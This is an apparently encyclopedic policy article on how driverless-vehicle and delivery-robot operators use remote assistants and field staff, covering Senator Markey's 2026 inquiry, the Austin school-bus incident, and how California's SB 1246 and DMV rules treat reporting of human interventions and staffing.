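# Duties on operators of driverless vehicles and delivery robots to report human interventions and support-staff conditions

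## What remote and field staff do for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are cars, vans and trucks that drive themselves on public roads with nobody at the controls. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving the automated driving system. Operators are the companies that run fleets of these vehicles or of small delivery robots, and all of them still employ people to help the machines. Remote agents work in operations centres, sometimes on another continent, and respond when a vehicle signals for help. Field staff travel to vehicles that have stopped or crashed. Some legislators want operators to report how often these people step in and under what conditions they work. Whether such a duty makes sense, and how to word it, depends on what the staff do.

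Most of the public detail comes from letters that seven operators sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. One is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written for Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks. The others came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The letters are the companies' own accounts, addressed to a critic. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, reported that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for more than 3,000 vehicles, which make over 400,000 paid trips a week.

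### From request to answer

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group under the standards body SAE, gives an example in its 2023 best practice on remote assistance, which AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary sprayed lines lead traffic onto the shoulder. The vehicle detects the lines, but its rules normally keep it off the shoulder. This conflict triggers the vehicle to send camera images and other sensor data to the operations centre with a request for confirmation.

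Companies' vehicles behave differently while they wait for remote staff to answer a request. Motional's vehicles typically come to a controlled stop and attach a proposed plan to the request. According to Waymo's letter, its system keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits, and sends some requests even when it could confidently proceed.

Software then matches the request with a person. At Waymo, this is any free agent certified for that type of request. Tesla agents watch a queue and connect only to the vehicles the software assigns them. The easiest tasks are checking whether a car is occupied or clean. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the exchange to phoning a friend.

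The vehicle receives the agent's advice and can reject it. In a video cited by Waymo, an agent proposes a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space and merges as the agent suggested. May Mobility's system can also reject, adjust or delay what an agent proposes. The agent meanwhile returns to the pool and waits for a request from another vehicle. At Waymo, the exchange typically lasts seconds.

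Waymo says its vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of assistance requests before an agent answers. A request is therefore different from an intervention, in which a person's input reaches the vehicle or a person moves it. Requiring operators to report requests as interventions would greatly overstate how much help Waymo's cars receive.

Requests can also arrive faster than usual. During a San Francisco outage in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals, Waymo's cars sent what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests, The Spokesman-Review reported. The cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes check with an agent first. Some stopped for longer than usual, and residents photographed robotaxis blocking intersections and others being taken away on flatbed trucks.

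### Assistance, driving and recovery

The usual definitions of remote assistance and remote driving come from SAE's standard J3016, last revised in 2021. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes them and compares them with later usage. Both definitions rely on the term "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is there. In remote assistance, a distant human gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when it meets a situation it cannot manage, to help it continue its trip. The vehicle keeps the driving task throughout. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of that task in real time, including braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes.

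The consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (SAE International, 2023) describes remote assistance in its abstract as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". The consortium also excludes dispatching, monitoring and customer support from the category, even where the same employee does several of these jobs in one shift. A rule requiring reports on "remote assistants" would have to specify whether it applies to the task or to the employee who performs it.

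Some actions fit neither definition well. Shi and colleagues describe a category that other researchers call "remote intervention", in which a person lets a waiting vehicle drive on, orders a safe stop, switches the system off, or sounds the horn. These commands override the automated driving system without anyone steering. A drafting note in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that the working group on automated driving reached no consensus on the terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". The note proposes explaining that the two were never meant to differ. A law that uses the word "intervention" will therefore have to define it.

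J3016 does not define field recovery among these terms, but Senate Bill 1246, as summarised in the California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles*, lists "local incident technicians" separately from remote assistants and remote drivers. Field recovery begins when remote advice is not enough. If Motional's agents cannot resolve a situation, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition (a stable stop), and the company may send someone. Waymo tells riders that it will send its Roadside Assistance team after a collision, and if necessary when a car has pulled over or stopped in the road.

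Remote and field work overlap most in emergencies. Waymo assigns these to its Event Response Team, senior agents based in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Sometimes the person who moves the vehicle works for neither the operator nor its contractors, so a duty to report only what the operator's own staff do would miss the intervention. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a robotaxi, spent nearly a minute disengaging the automated driving system while in contact with Waymo, and drove the car into a parking garage.

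### What agents can do to a vehicle

Aurora, May Mobility and Motional allow advice only. Aurora wrote that its trucks are designed so that nobody can control the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. May Mobility's agents have no access to the controls, but they can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so they have some influence on how it drives. Motional's agents approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. In limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene, they may also direct the vehicle to move or stop, which comes close to the "remote intervention" that Shi and colleagues describe. Nuro and Zoox similarly say that their staff supply structured input or suggest paths, and that the vehicle decides whether to act.

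Tesla goes further and lets its agents move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock doors, reboot systems and change the destination. As a last resort, they can drive the car. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph, though elsewhere the letter describes direct input as starting only when the car is stationary. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an agent can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a first responder or company representative.

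A reporting duty would need to cover both remote driving and field recovery to allow fair comparisons between companies. A Tesla agent can remotely drive a stuck car to the side of the road, while a Motional car in the same situation might wait for field staff. Motional would report nothing under a duty that covered only remote driving, and a duty that covered only field recovery would make Tesla look better than it is.

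Waymo is harder to classify. It wrote that it has never used remote driving and has no staff who can start driving a car remotely. It also described a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road to creep forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Waymo classifies this as assistance, but on a plain reading of J3016, a person who decides that the car moves now, in this direction and at this speed, is performing at least part of the driving task in real time. A drafter can avoid this dispute by naming the act itself, for example "any movement of the vehicle that a person commands from outside it".

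### The Austin school bus

The best-documented case of an agent's mistake happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The facts come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on March 3.

A school bus had stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An unoccupied Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed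 the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Texas law forbids what all six did. Waymo's car was the only one that had stopped and requested help, and the help was wrong.

Waymo had already recalled its software because of a fault involving school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo said its software could classify a car yielding to a bus as being in the bus's way and make the car drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, eight weeks before the Oltorf Street event. The recall report does not attribute any of the fault to remote agents. But in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo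 to describe the role of remote assistance in deciding whether a car may proceed past a stopped school bus, and to provide video of any incident in which agents had taken part.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause yet, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Its investigators are also looking at other school-bus passings in Austin, including one on March 25 that Talk1370 reported. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations under review came after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des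 infractions*). The number of these events that involved an agent is not public.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Zoox made the strongest claim, that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's staff report on the letters, states that the Austin case casts doubt on the assurance. It does, but two of the report's possible explanations look weak. One is that the agent lacked a US driver's licence, but Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The other is a delayed signal, but the car was standing still and the stop arms were out both before and after the answer, so a lag of a fraction of a second would have changed little.

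A more likely explanation is that the car had little to check the Austin agent's answer against. A vehicle can test a suggested path against its sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way, and Waymo says its system refuses unsafe "path suggestions". But the Austin agent supplied a fact that the car had failed to establish for itself, not a path. The car could still have braked for a child in the road, as Waymo said of its sensors in the recall report, but that ability does not protect against all bad advice.

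The case also fits the definitions poorly. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that J3016 makes classifying objects part of the driving task, which the vehicle must perform itself. On that strict reading, an agent may identify an object but may not tell the vehicle what it is. Shi and colleagues, in their review of later literature, count object classification as a normal part of assistance, and Waymo evidently does too.

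### Why disclose, and the operators' reply

The first argument for disclosure is about safety, and it depends on whether remote assistance is safety work. The consortium says it is not, because the vehicle alone is responsible for safe driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed when AutoVision News interviewed him about the best practice. He said that frequent calls are a cost problem and that the danger is a confused vehicle that fails to call. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) disputes the premise, arguing that a situation the vehicle cannot manage could itself carry unreasonable risk. The Austin case supports this objection, because the vehicle did call for help and the answer it received sent it past the bus.

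Markey's office also argues that companies sell these vehicles as autonomous, and the public cannot judge that claim without knowing how often people help. All seven companies refused to say how often. Working conditions are a further reason for reporting, and Markey also asked about workers' hours and fatigue. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and on how long they spend on each request, and pressure to work faster could plausibly lead them to make more mistakes.

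Operators reply that crashes are the better measure. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" and cited its crash record instead. It said that over its first 127 million driverless miles, it had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. May Mobility objected that without a standard definition, the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead.

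Those are good objections to ranking companies by raw counts, but weaker ones to disclosing what agents tell the vehicles and what happens next. The Austin car hit nobody, so crash statistics leave the event out. Markey had also asked for every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to answer that question, citing confidentiality, in a letter sent five weeks after the event on East Oltorf Street. Two weeks after the letter, the NTSB published the agent's answer of "No".

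## What legislators have asked for and what has become law

Waymo could leave one of Markey's questions unanswered because an individual senator, unlike a statute, cannot compel a reply. In May 2026 the California Senate voted to require companies to report monthly how often people had taken control of their driverless vehicles. The law the governor signed in September instead mainly covers field staff and emergencies.

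### What Markey's inquiry obtained

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the seven companies on February 3, 2026, with 14 questions. He asked how often agents step in, measured as remote sessions per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. A rate per mile or trip keeps a large fleet from looking worse just because of its size. The share of sessions that changed the plan distinguishes confirming that a car is empty from sending it around a fire engine. All seven companies declined to answer, some citing trade secrets, and follow-up questions from Markey's staff did not change that.

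In their voluntary answers, the companies were more forthcoming about who their agents are and how fast the connection is than about how often those agents intervene. Waymo disclosed that half of its agents work overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Motional said that all its agents hold US licences except a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

The question about latency left room for interpretation, and the answers varied. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent and 80 on the way back, while Aurora and Tesla gave no estimates. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded from this spread that each company sets its own safety threshold. That may be right, but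 some of the spread could come from differences in what the companies measured. The office also compared the figures with research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but conceded that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance, which most of these agents provide.

On March 31, Markey (2026) sent the findings to NHTSA and asked it to investigate the industry's remote assistance operations. The letter is milder than the staff report. In it, Markey grants that agents "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The investigation he requested would provide less than a standing reporting duty, because it would gather records from one period rather than a continuing series that a regulator could follow as fleets grow.

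NHTSA does not appear to have opened an industry-wide investigation. It has asked about remote assistance in its school-bus inquiries, which concern only Waymo, so it can seek this kind of information when it suspects a defect. It would learn less about a company whose remote agents make mistakes that never prompt a defect inquiry.

### California's first version

Seven weeks after Markey's letters, California had a bill, Senate Bill 1246, that would have made some of these answers compulsory. Dave Cortese, a San Jose Democrat who chairs the state Senate's transportation committee, wrote the bill. SEIU California, a labour union with 750,000 members, promoted it as its sponsor.

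The Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), a staff analysis, describes the bill's March 24 text. Operators would have had to keep records of how they staffed and assigned remote assistants, remote drivers and field staff, along with their response times and their responses to emergencies, immobilizations, obstructions, accidents and requests from first responders. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles, and its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, could have asked for these records at any time.

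Operators would also have sent both agencies a monthly count of incidents in which "manual control" of a vehicle was necessary, or in which remote or field staff exercised control. The agencies would have posted the figures on their websites.

This was the closest any of these proposals came to a public count of interventions, but the word "control" could have let companies leave out remote assistance. Most of the seven companies insist that their agents advise and never control, so they could have reported zero for remote assistance, however often their agents answered questions. The wrong answer in Austin would probably not have appeared in the statistics. Here too, a drafter would have to name the act to be counted, for example as "any answer or instruction that a person sends to the vehicle".

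Industry opponents also complained that the bill confused remote driving with remote assistance, but for different reasons. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), they wrote that the bill "conflates these distinct functions" and so would impose driving qualifications on people who do not drive. They pointed out that the DMV's forthcoming rules kept the two apart.

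The March text also would not have treated Tesla as an operator, although the Senate Committee on Transportation noted that most recent complaints about withheld data concerned Tesla. The company's system in California still legally requires a supervising driver, but Tesla is the company that told Markey its agents can drive a car remotely.

The same analysis said that reporting was "not a primary focus of the bill", but it gave a good reason for the staffing records, which was that legislators knew little about staffing. It said that data on the number of vehicles per agent was difficult to obtain and that little was known about Waymo's field staff, including how many there are, how fast they arrive and whether Waymo employs them directly.

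### The fight over a staffing ratio

Besides reporting, the March text required at least one remote agent for every three passenger vehicles at all times. Waymo's figures of about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles imply one agent for about 43 vehicles. The actual number of vehicles per agent is probably lower, since some cars will be parked or charging at any given moment. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) says it is unclear how many are operating at once, though staffing records could have resolved this.

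Research gave the ratio little support. The Senate transportation staff found studies recommending anything from two to twelve vehicles per agent. The Assembly staff relied on Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, which found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to watch, and could handle up to nine during a surge. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault and handing over control unnecessarily. On this evidence, the ratio in the March text would have made agents worse at their work.

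But the study measured continuous watching, whereas Waymo's agents only answer requests. Their workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes to handle, and a ratio derived from watching is little help in estimating either. The Assembly analysis mentions that the researchers studied watching on its own, but still treats one to five as the ratio that research recommends.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents the companies, argued that the legislature should not put any ratio into law. It wanted lawmakers to see first how companies coped with a new requirement to connect emergency officials to a remote agent within 30 seconds. That requirement comes from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law that took effect on July 1, 2026. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected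 that the bill would restart the reforms begun by that law and add "rigid, prescriptive rules" instead of performance-based standards.

These are strong objections to a law that fixes the number of vehicles per agent, but much weaker objections to one that only requires companies to report it. A company that reports its ratio can still choose it, and a regulator who prefers to judge performance needs performance data. If nobody knows the right ratio, a few years of staffing and incident records would be a sensible way to look for it.

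### How the counts disappeared

On May 14, before the data duties were dropped, the bill's author loosened the ratio to one agent per five vehicles. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246* (2026), he also replaced a rule that field staff reach the scene within ten minutes with one requiring immediate dispatch and arrival within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. The same analysis put the DMV's one-time cost of writing rules for the bill at about $115,000 and called the cost of posting the monthly statistics minor, so expense to the state does not explain why the counts were later dropped.

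The full Senate passed the bill 27 to 9 on May 27, with the staffing records and the monthly public counts still in it.

The bill lost these provisions in the Assembly's transportation committee, which heard it on June 22. The committee's staff recommended deleting the ratio, five items from the section on data and a further subsection. The five items and the subsection appear to be the staffing records and the monthly counts, because neither is in the next committee's summary of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), dated July 1. That committee's staff also noticed that the bill still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", a term left over from the deleted ratio and not used anywhere in the bill.

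The main reason given for cutting the data duties was that they duplicated new DMV regulations, in force since April 28, which already required companies to report immobilizations, mileage and failures of the system that performs the driving task. The committee's staff acknowledged that the DMV does not collect the number of times manual control was necessary, but argued that the reports of system failures would provide the same information because such failures ultimately require manual control.

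This argument holds for a car that breaks down and needs a person to move it, but not for a car that is working normally and sends a question to an agent. In the Austin case, for example, a company could reasonably say that its driving system never failed. Duplication also does not explain why the staffing records were dropped. The analysis identifies no existing DMV report that contains them and gives no other reason for dropping them.

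The bill's supporters did not push for either duty. In the transcript of the June 22 hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), no witness mentions the staffing records or the monthly counts. SEIU's representative, Matt Lege, said that public employees should not be "acting as roadside assistance" for private companies, and wanted field staff on hand and remote drivers based in the United States. Megan Subers, for the California Professional Firefighters, said members most often asked for a way to disable a vehicle and, if necessary, move it. The firefighters had earlier told the Senate that San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 70 cases in 2023 in which driverless vehicles interfered at fire or medical scenes.

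Firefighters understandably did not spend their two minutes of testimony on monthly statistics, which do not help them get a robotaxi moved off their hose. The union had more reason to want the staffing records, which would have shown how much work each agent handles. But its recorded arguments were about where agents work and how quickly help arrives, and the committee noted the union's view that jobs created by driverless vehicles should stay in the country.

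Cortese accepted the amendments but said he still believed remote operations needed more oversight. Sarah Boot, speaking for the industry association, thanked the committee for removing the ratio and changed the association's position from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended". Waymo's representative said the bill was moving in the right direction, but Tesla remained opposed.

Governor Gavin Newsom's vetoes of three bills on driverless vehicles in 2023 and 2024, including one on reporting, may also have encouraged compromise. By August, supporters based their case for SB 1246 on emergencies. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) presented the bill as a way to stop local crews from having to deal with stalled vehicles on their own. The Assembly passed it on August 30 by 65 votes to 11, the Senate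 agreed to the changes the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 30.

### What the California law requires

The law is Chapter 1021 of the Statutes of 2026, and its duties start on July 1, 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the full text, but the summary above it is wrong because it still describes the one-to-three ratio and other abandoned provisions.

Section 38805 contains the reporting duty. A manufacturer must keep records of the response times of its field staff. It must also record its responses to six kinds of event:

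- fleetwide emergencies or system failures
- emergency events
- immobilizations
- obstructions
- crashes
- requests from emergency officials

The manufacturer sends these records to the DMV every quarter. The DMV must publish quarterly summary statistics for each manufacturer and may share the records with the Public Utilities Commission if the commission asks.

Unlike the March text, this section does not mention remote agents, and it does not require companies to report how many are on duty, how many vehicles each supports or how often they send advice. A company could double the number of vehicles per agent without having to report the change under section 38805. The change would affect the statistics only if slower help led to more stoppages or worse responses.

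The DMV may be able to recover part of what the legislature removed. Section 38805 covers "responses" to immobilizations and obstructions without saying whose, and the first person to respond to a stuck vehicle is often a remote agent. The law also lets the DMV decide how companies submit the records. The DMV could therefore design a form on which companies report, for each immobilization, when an agent connected, what the agent did and when field staff left for the scene. A company could object that the legislature deleted a duty to report human control and did not intend the DMV to restore it through a form. Even if the DMV prevailed, the form would cover only the listed events and would leave out advice that kept a vehicle from getting stuck.

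"Response time" is also open to interpretation, because the clock could start when the vehicle stops, when the company learns of it, when an official asks for help or when a technician sets off. Section 38802 requires the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times, and refers to a technician's arrival after an official or a 911 centre requests one. Section 38805 gives no starting point. Unless the DMV sets one, a company that counts from dispatch will report a shorter time for the same incident than one that counts from the stoppage.

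Early versions of the bill also placed the duties on the "operator", but the final law places them on the "autonomous vehicle manufacturer". The change makes little difference at Waymo, but it matters more for the robotaxi service planned by Nuro, Lucid and Uber, in which Lucid supplies the cars, Nuro the driving software and Uber the booking platform. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in July that it was unclear whether the Vehicle Code defined the term, and the chapter's list of definitions still does not include it. Drafters elsewhere would do better to put the duty on the company that holds the operating permit, and to require it to collect the figures from any contractor that employs the agents.

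The law also has a rule on remote staffing, outside its reporting section. Manufacturers must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident where their support is requested, except when a wider network failure cuts the connection. They must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they plan for. This performance standard replaces the fixed ratio, much as the critics wanted. But section 38805 does not specifically require records of how long a vehicle's request waits for an agent, which a regulator would need in order to check compliance.

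The rules on where agents can work narrowed in a similar way. The law's opening findings still state that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States, but the binding section imposes this requirement only on remote drivers, who must also hold a licence valid in California. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so by its own account its agents in the Philippines can continue as before. Whether the DMV agrees may depend on how it classifies the tool that lets an agent make a stopped car creep forward.

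### Other bills on reporting

California's legislature had already passed a broader reporting bill in 2024, Assemblymember Haney's Assembly Bill 3061, but it did not become law. It would have required manufacturers to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement involving their vehicles in the state, and any assault on or harassment of a passenger or safety driver. A version summarised by LegiPlex would also have required quarterly reports of mileage, immobilizations and certain traffic violations. The DMV would have kept all the reports electronically and given them to state and local transport authorities on request.

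AB 3061 would have required reports of both stoppages and mileage, so the rate of stoppages could have been calculated. But its disengagement reports would not have covered human advice to a vehicle that kept driving itself, because a disengagement is a switch to manual driving.

Newsom supported the bill's intent but vetoed it because its timeline was "infeasible for the DMV to implement", according to the veto message quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Reporting would have started on July 31, 2025, less than a year after the veto, whereas SB 1246 gives the DMV 21 months from signature. A drafter can avoid the same objection by asking the receiving agency how long it needs.

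In Congress, the AV Safety Data Act would require companies to report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries to NHTSA. An unplanned stoppage is easier to define than an intervention because anyone can see a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane, whatever the company calls the help it receives. Regulators could use the mileage to compare stoppage rates between fleets, but the rate alone would not show whether a fleet had few stoppages because its vehicles rarely needed help or because the company's agents prevented them.

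A competing federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, was introduced in the House in February 2026. According to the Senate Committee on Transportation, it would create a more robust system for reporting accidents but also override state laws on driverless vehicles, potentially including SB 1246. Accident reports would not replace what California has enacted, because most stalled vehicles are not involved in a collision.

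None of these bills covers agents' hours, fatigue or pay. California came closest to addressing support staff's working conditions with the requirement to record staffing and assignments, which lasted from March to June. An older state law, Assembly Bill 96 of 2023, requires public transit employers to notify unions in writing about autonomous transit technology that affects their members and then bargain over it. It protects workers whose jobs the technology may change, but does not require figures on the agents who support driverless cars.

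The table sets out the main proposals and how far each has got.

| Proposal | What it would count or record | Who would receive it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's letters, February 2026 | Remote sessions per mile or trip; share that changed the driving plan; latency, licences and locations | Markey's office | All seven companies withheld the frequency; most answered on latency |
| SB 1246, March and May 2026 texts | Staffing and assignments; response times and responses; monthly number of incidents involving human control | DMV and Public Utilities Commission; monthly counts public | Passed the Senate on May 27; staffing records and monthly counts removed in the Assembly |
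| SB 1246 as enacted (Chapter 1021) | Field-staff response times; responses to emergencies, immobilizations, obstructions, crashes and officials' requests | DMV, quarterly; public summaries by manufacturer | Signed September 30, 2026; operative July 1, 2028 |
| AB 3061 (California, 2024) | Collisions, traffic violations, disengagements, assaults and harassment; in one version also mileage and immobilizations | DMV; state and local transport authorities on request | Vetoed |
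| AV Safety Data Act (Congress) | Mileage, unplanned stoppages, injuries | NHTSA | Proposed |
| SELF DRIVE Act (Congress, 2026) | Accidents | Federal authorities | Introduced in the House in February 2026 |

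## What operators must already report

The DMV's 2026 regulations require a company to report a system failure only when a person in the driver's seat takes over. A robotaxi has nobody in that seat, so these reports will not replace the monthly counts of human control that an Assembly committee removed from SB 1246.

Operators do send authorities other figures, which cover mileage, crashes and vehicles stuck in traffic in some detail but include little about support staff.

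### The DMV's reports

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for test vehicles, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets those for commercial service, which the DMV calls deployment. Operators send all the reports below to the DMV.

| Report | Trigger | Testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage | Driving in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
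| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because of a malfunction | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | The system brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly | No regular report |
| Crash | The company must report the crash to NHTSA | NHTSA's deadlines | NHTSA's deadlines |
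| Police notice | An officer alleges a traffic violation | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if urgent | The same |

The monthly duties took effect 120 days after the regulations did, in late August 2026. The first quarterly reports were for July to September.

Companies report each vehicle's autonomous miles, so the DMV can calculate a fleet's immobilizations per mile and compare that rate with other fleets' rates. It cannot calculate the rate for a single city, because the regulations require coordinates for each immobilization but no breakdown of miles by place. A drafter who wants local rates should require both immobilization coordinates and mileage by place.

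The deadlines also differ. Testing companies have about two weeks after the end of the month to report, while quarterly reports are due on the last day of the quarter, which leaves no time to check that day's events.

California has replaced its disengagement reports with reports of system failures. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had objected that safety drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons, and the DMV agreed. Companies must now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This leaves out a lot of harmless events, but it also means the company decides whether a takeover responded to a malfunction or was just a precaution.

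For vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, the DMV chose immobilizations as the measure instead.

### When a stuck car counts

The California DMV defines a vehicle as immobilized when it stops in an active travel lane of a public road, cannot continue driving, and needs either to be retrieved or to be driven by a person, on the spot or remotely. The definition sets no minimum duration. A car that stops on the shoulder does not count, even if field staff have to collect it. On a plain reading, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an agent suggests a way around the obstacle does not count either.

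That second exclusion matters most for a duty to report interventions, because events that remote assistance resolves are left out of the figures. An operator could halve its reported immobilizations by improving its driving software or by hiring more agents, and the DMV would see the same fall either way.

For each immobilization, the company reports:

- the date, time, coordinates, vehicle number and speed limit
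- how many minutes the vehicle stood before a person drove it, on the spot or remotely
- what the company tried first: the automated driving system, remote assistance or something else
- how the vehicle left the lane, for example by remote driving, by a tow truck, or with a first responder or a company employee at the wheel
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stood on rail tracks
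- whether other vehicles of the same manufacturer were stuck within 50 metres at the same time

The last item would help identify events like the San Francisco outage of December 2025, when several Waymo cars stopped during a surge of requests. But it would cover only the cars that somebody had to drive or retrieve, not those that waited for an agent and then drove on.

Remote assistance appears in these recurring reports only as an option in two fields, one for what the company tried first and one for how the vehicle left the lane. Neither field records when the agent connected, how many attempts the agent made or what the agent advised.

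The form also conflicts with the definition of immobilization, because it lists a command from a remote assistant as one way for a vehicle to leave the lane. If a command was enough, nobody had to retrieve or drive the vehicle, so arguably no immobilization took place. One company might report such cases while another leaves them out, and the second would appear to have the more reliable fleet. The field for minutes has a similar problem, because the count ends when a person drives the vehicle, and nobody drives a vehicle that is towed away. The DMV could fix both problems in the instructions for its template, and will have an occasion to do so before July 2028, when companies must begin keeping the records that SB 1246 requires.

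### Rules on remote agents

The DMV regulates remote agents mainly by setting qualifications and requiring companies to keep records. It distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, much as SAE standard J3016 does, and sets much stricter rules for the drivers.

A remote driver needs a DMV permit and a driver's licence held for three years. The driver may have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that caused injury or death, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence, training, and certification for each type of request the company assigns them. Companies must record where the assistant's licence was issued, but the regulations do not specify a country, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear to qualify.

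The California DMV had first proposed permits for remote assistants too. It said it dropped them because assistants do not perform the driving task and because permits would be a burden when staff "may frequently enter or leave a manufacturer's employment". High turnover is a fair objection to individual permits, but a regulator worried about inexperienced agents would want to know the turnover rate, and companies could report it without a permit system.

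The distinction between remote assistants and remote drivers may matter for the tool that lets a Waymo agent make a stopped car creep off a high-speed road. Waymo calls this assistance. The DMV's regulations offer some support for that view, since they require remote assistants to be able to make a vehicle move as an emergency official directs, and the immobilization form has an option for vehicles moved by an assistant's command. But the regulations also define a remote driver as anyone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, so they could also be read to treat use of the tool as remote driving.

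#### Staffing

Companies must describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many agents should be available at a given time. Because they only have to describe the method, a company could tell the DMV that it forecasts demand without stating that the forecast produced 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles.

Under the rules for commercial service, a company must notify the DMV within ten business days of certain changes to its permit details, including "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers". Read literally, this would require the company to tell the DMV whenever a remote assistant or driver joins or leaves. The DMV seems unlikely to have meant that, given its reasons for dropping the permits, but the text does not limit the phrase to changes in policy or contractor.

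A California DMV draft would have required companies to report the number, locations and response times of the field staff who retrieve vehicles. The DMV removed the requirement after companies commented that this information is "dynamic" and varies with operational needs. Because such figures soon go out of date in a permit application, that is a reason to collect them every month or quarter instead, as the DMV does with mileage. SB 1246 later restored the requirement to report response times, but not the number of staff.

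#### Latency and working hours

Applicants for a driverless permit must also submit a description of their safety case, the structured argument that their system is acceptably safe. The description must include what triggers remote assistance, response times, the data that agents receive, and the average and maximum latency between vehicle and agent. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency estimates, but either company would have to give them to the DMV to operate without a driver in California.

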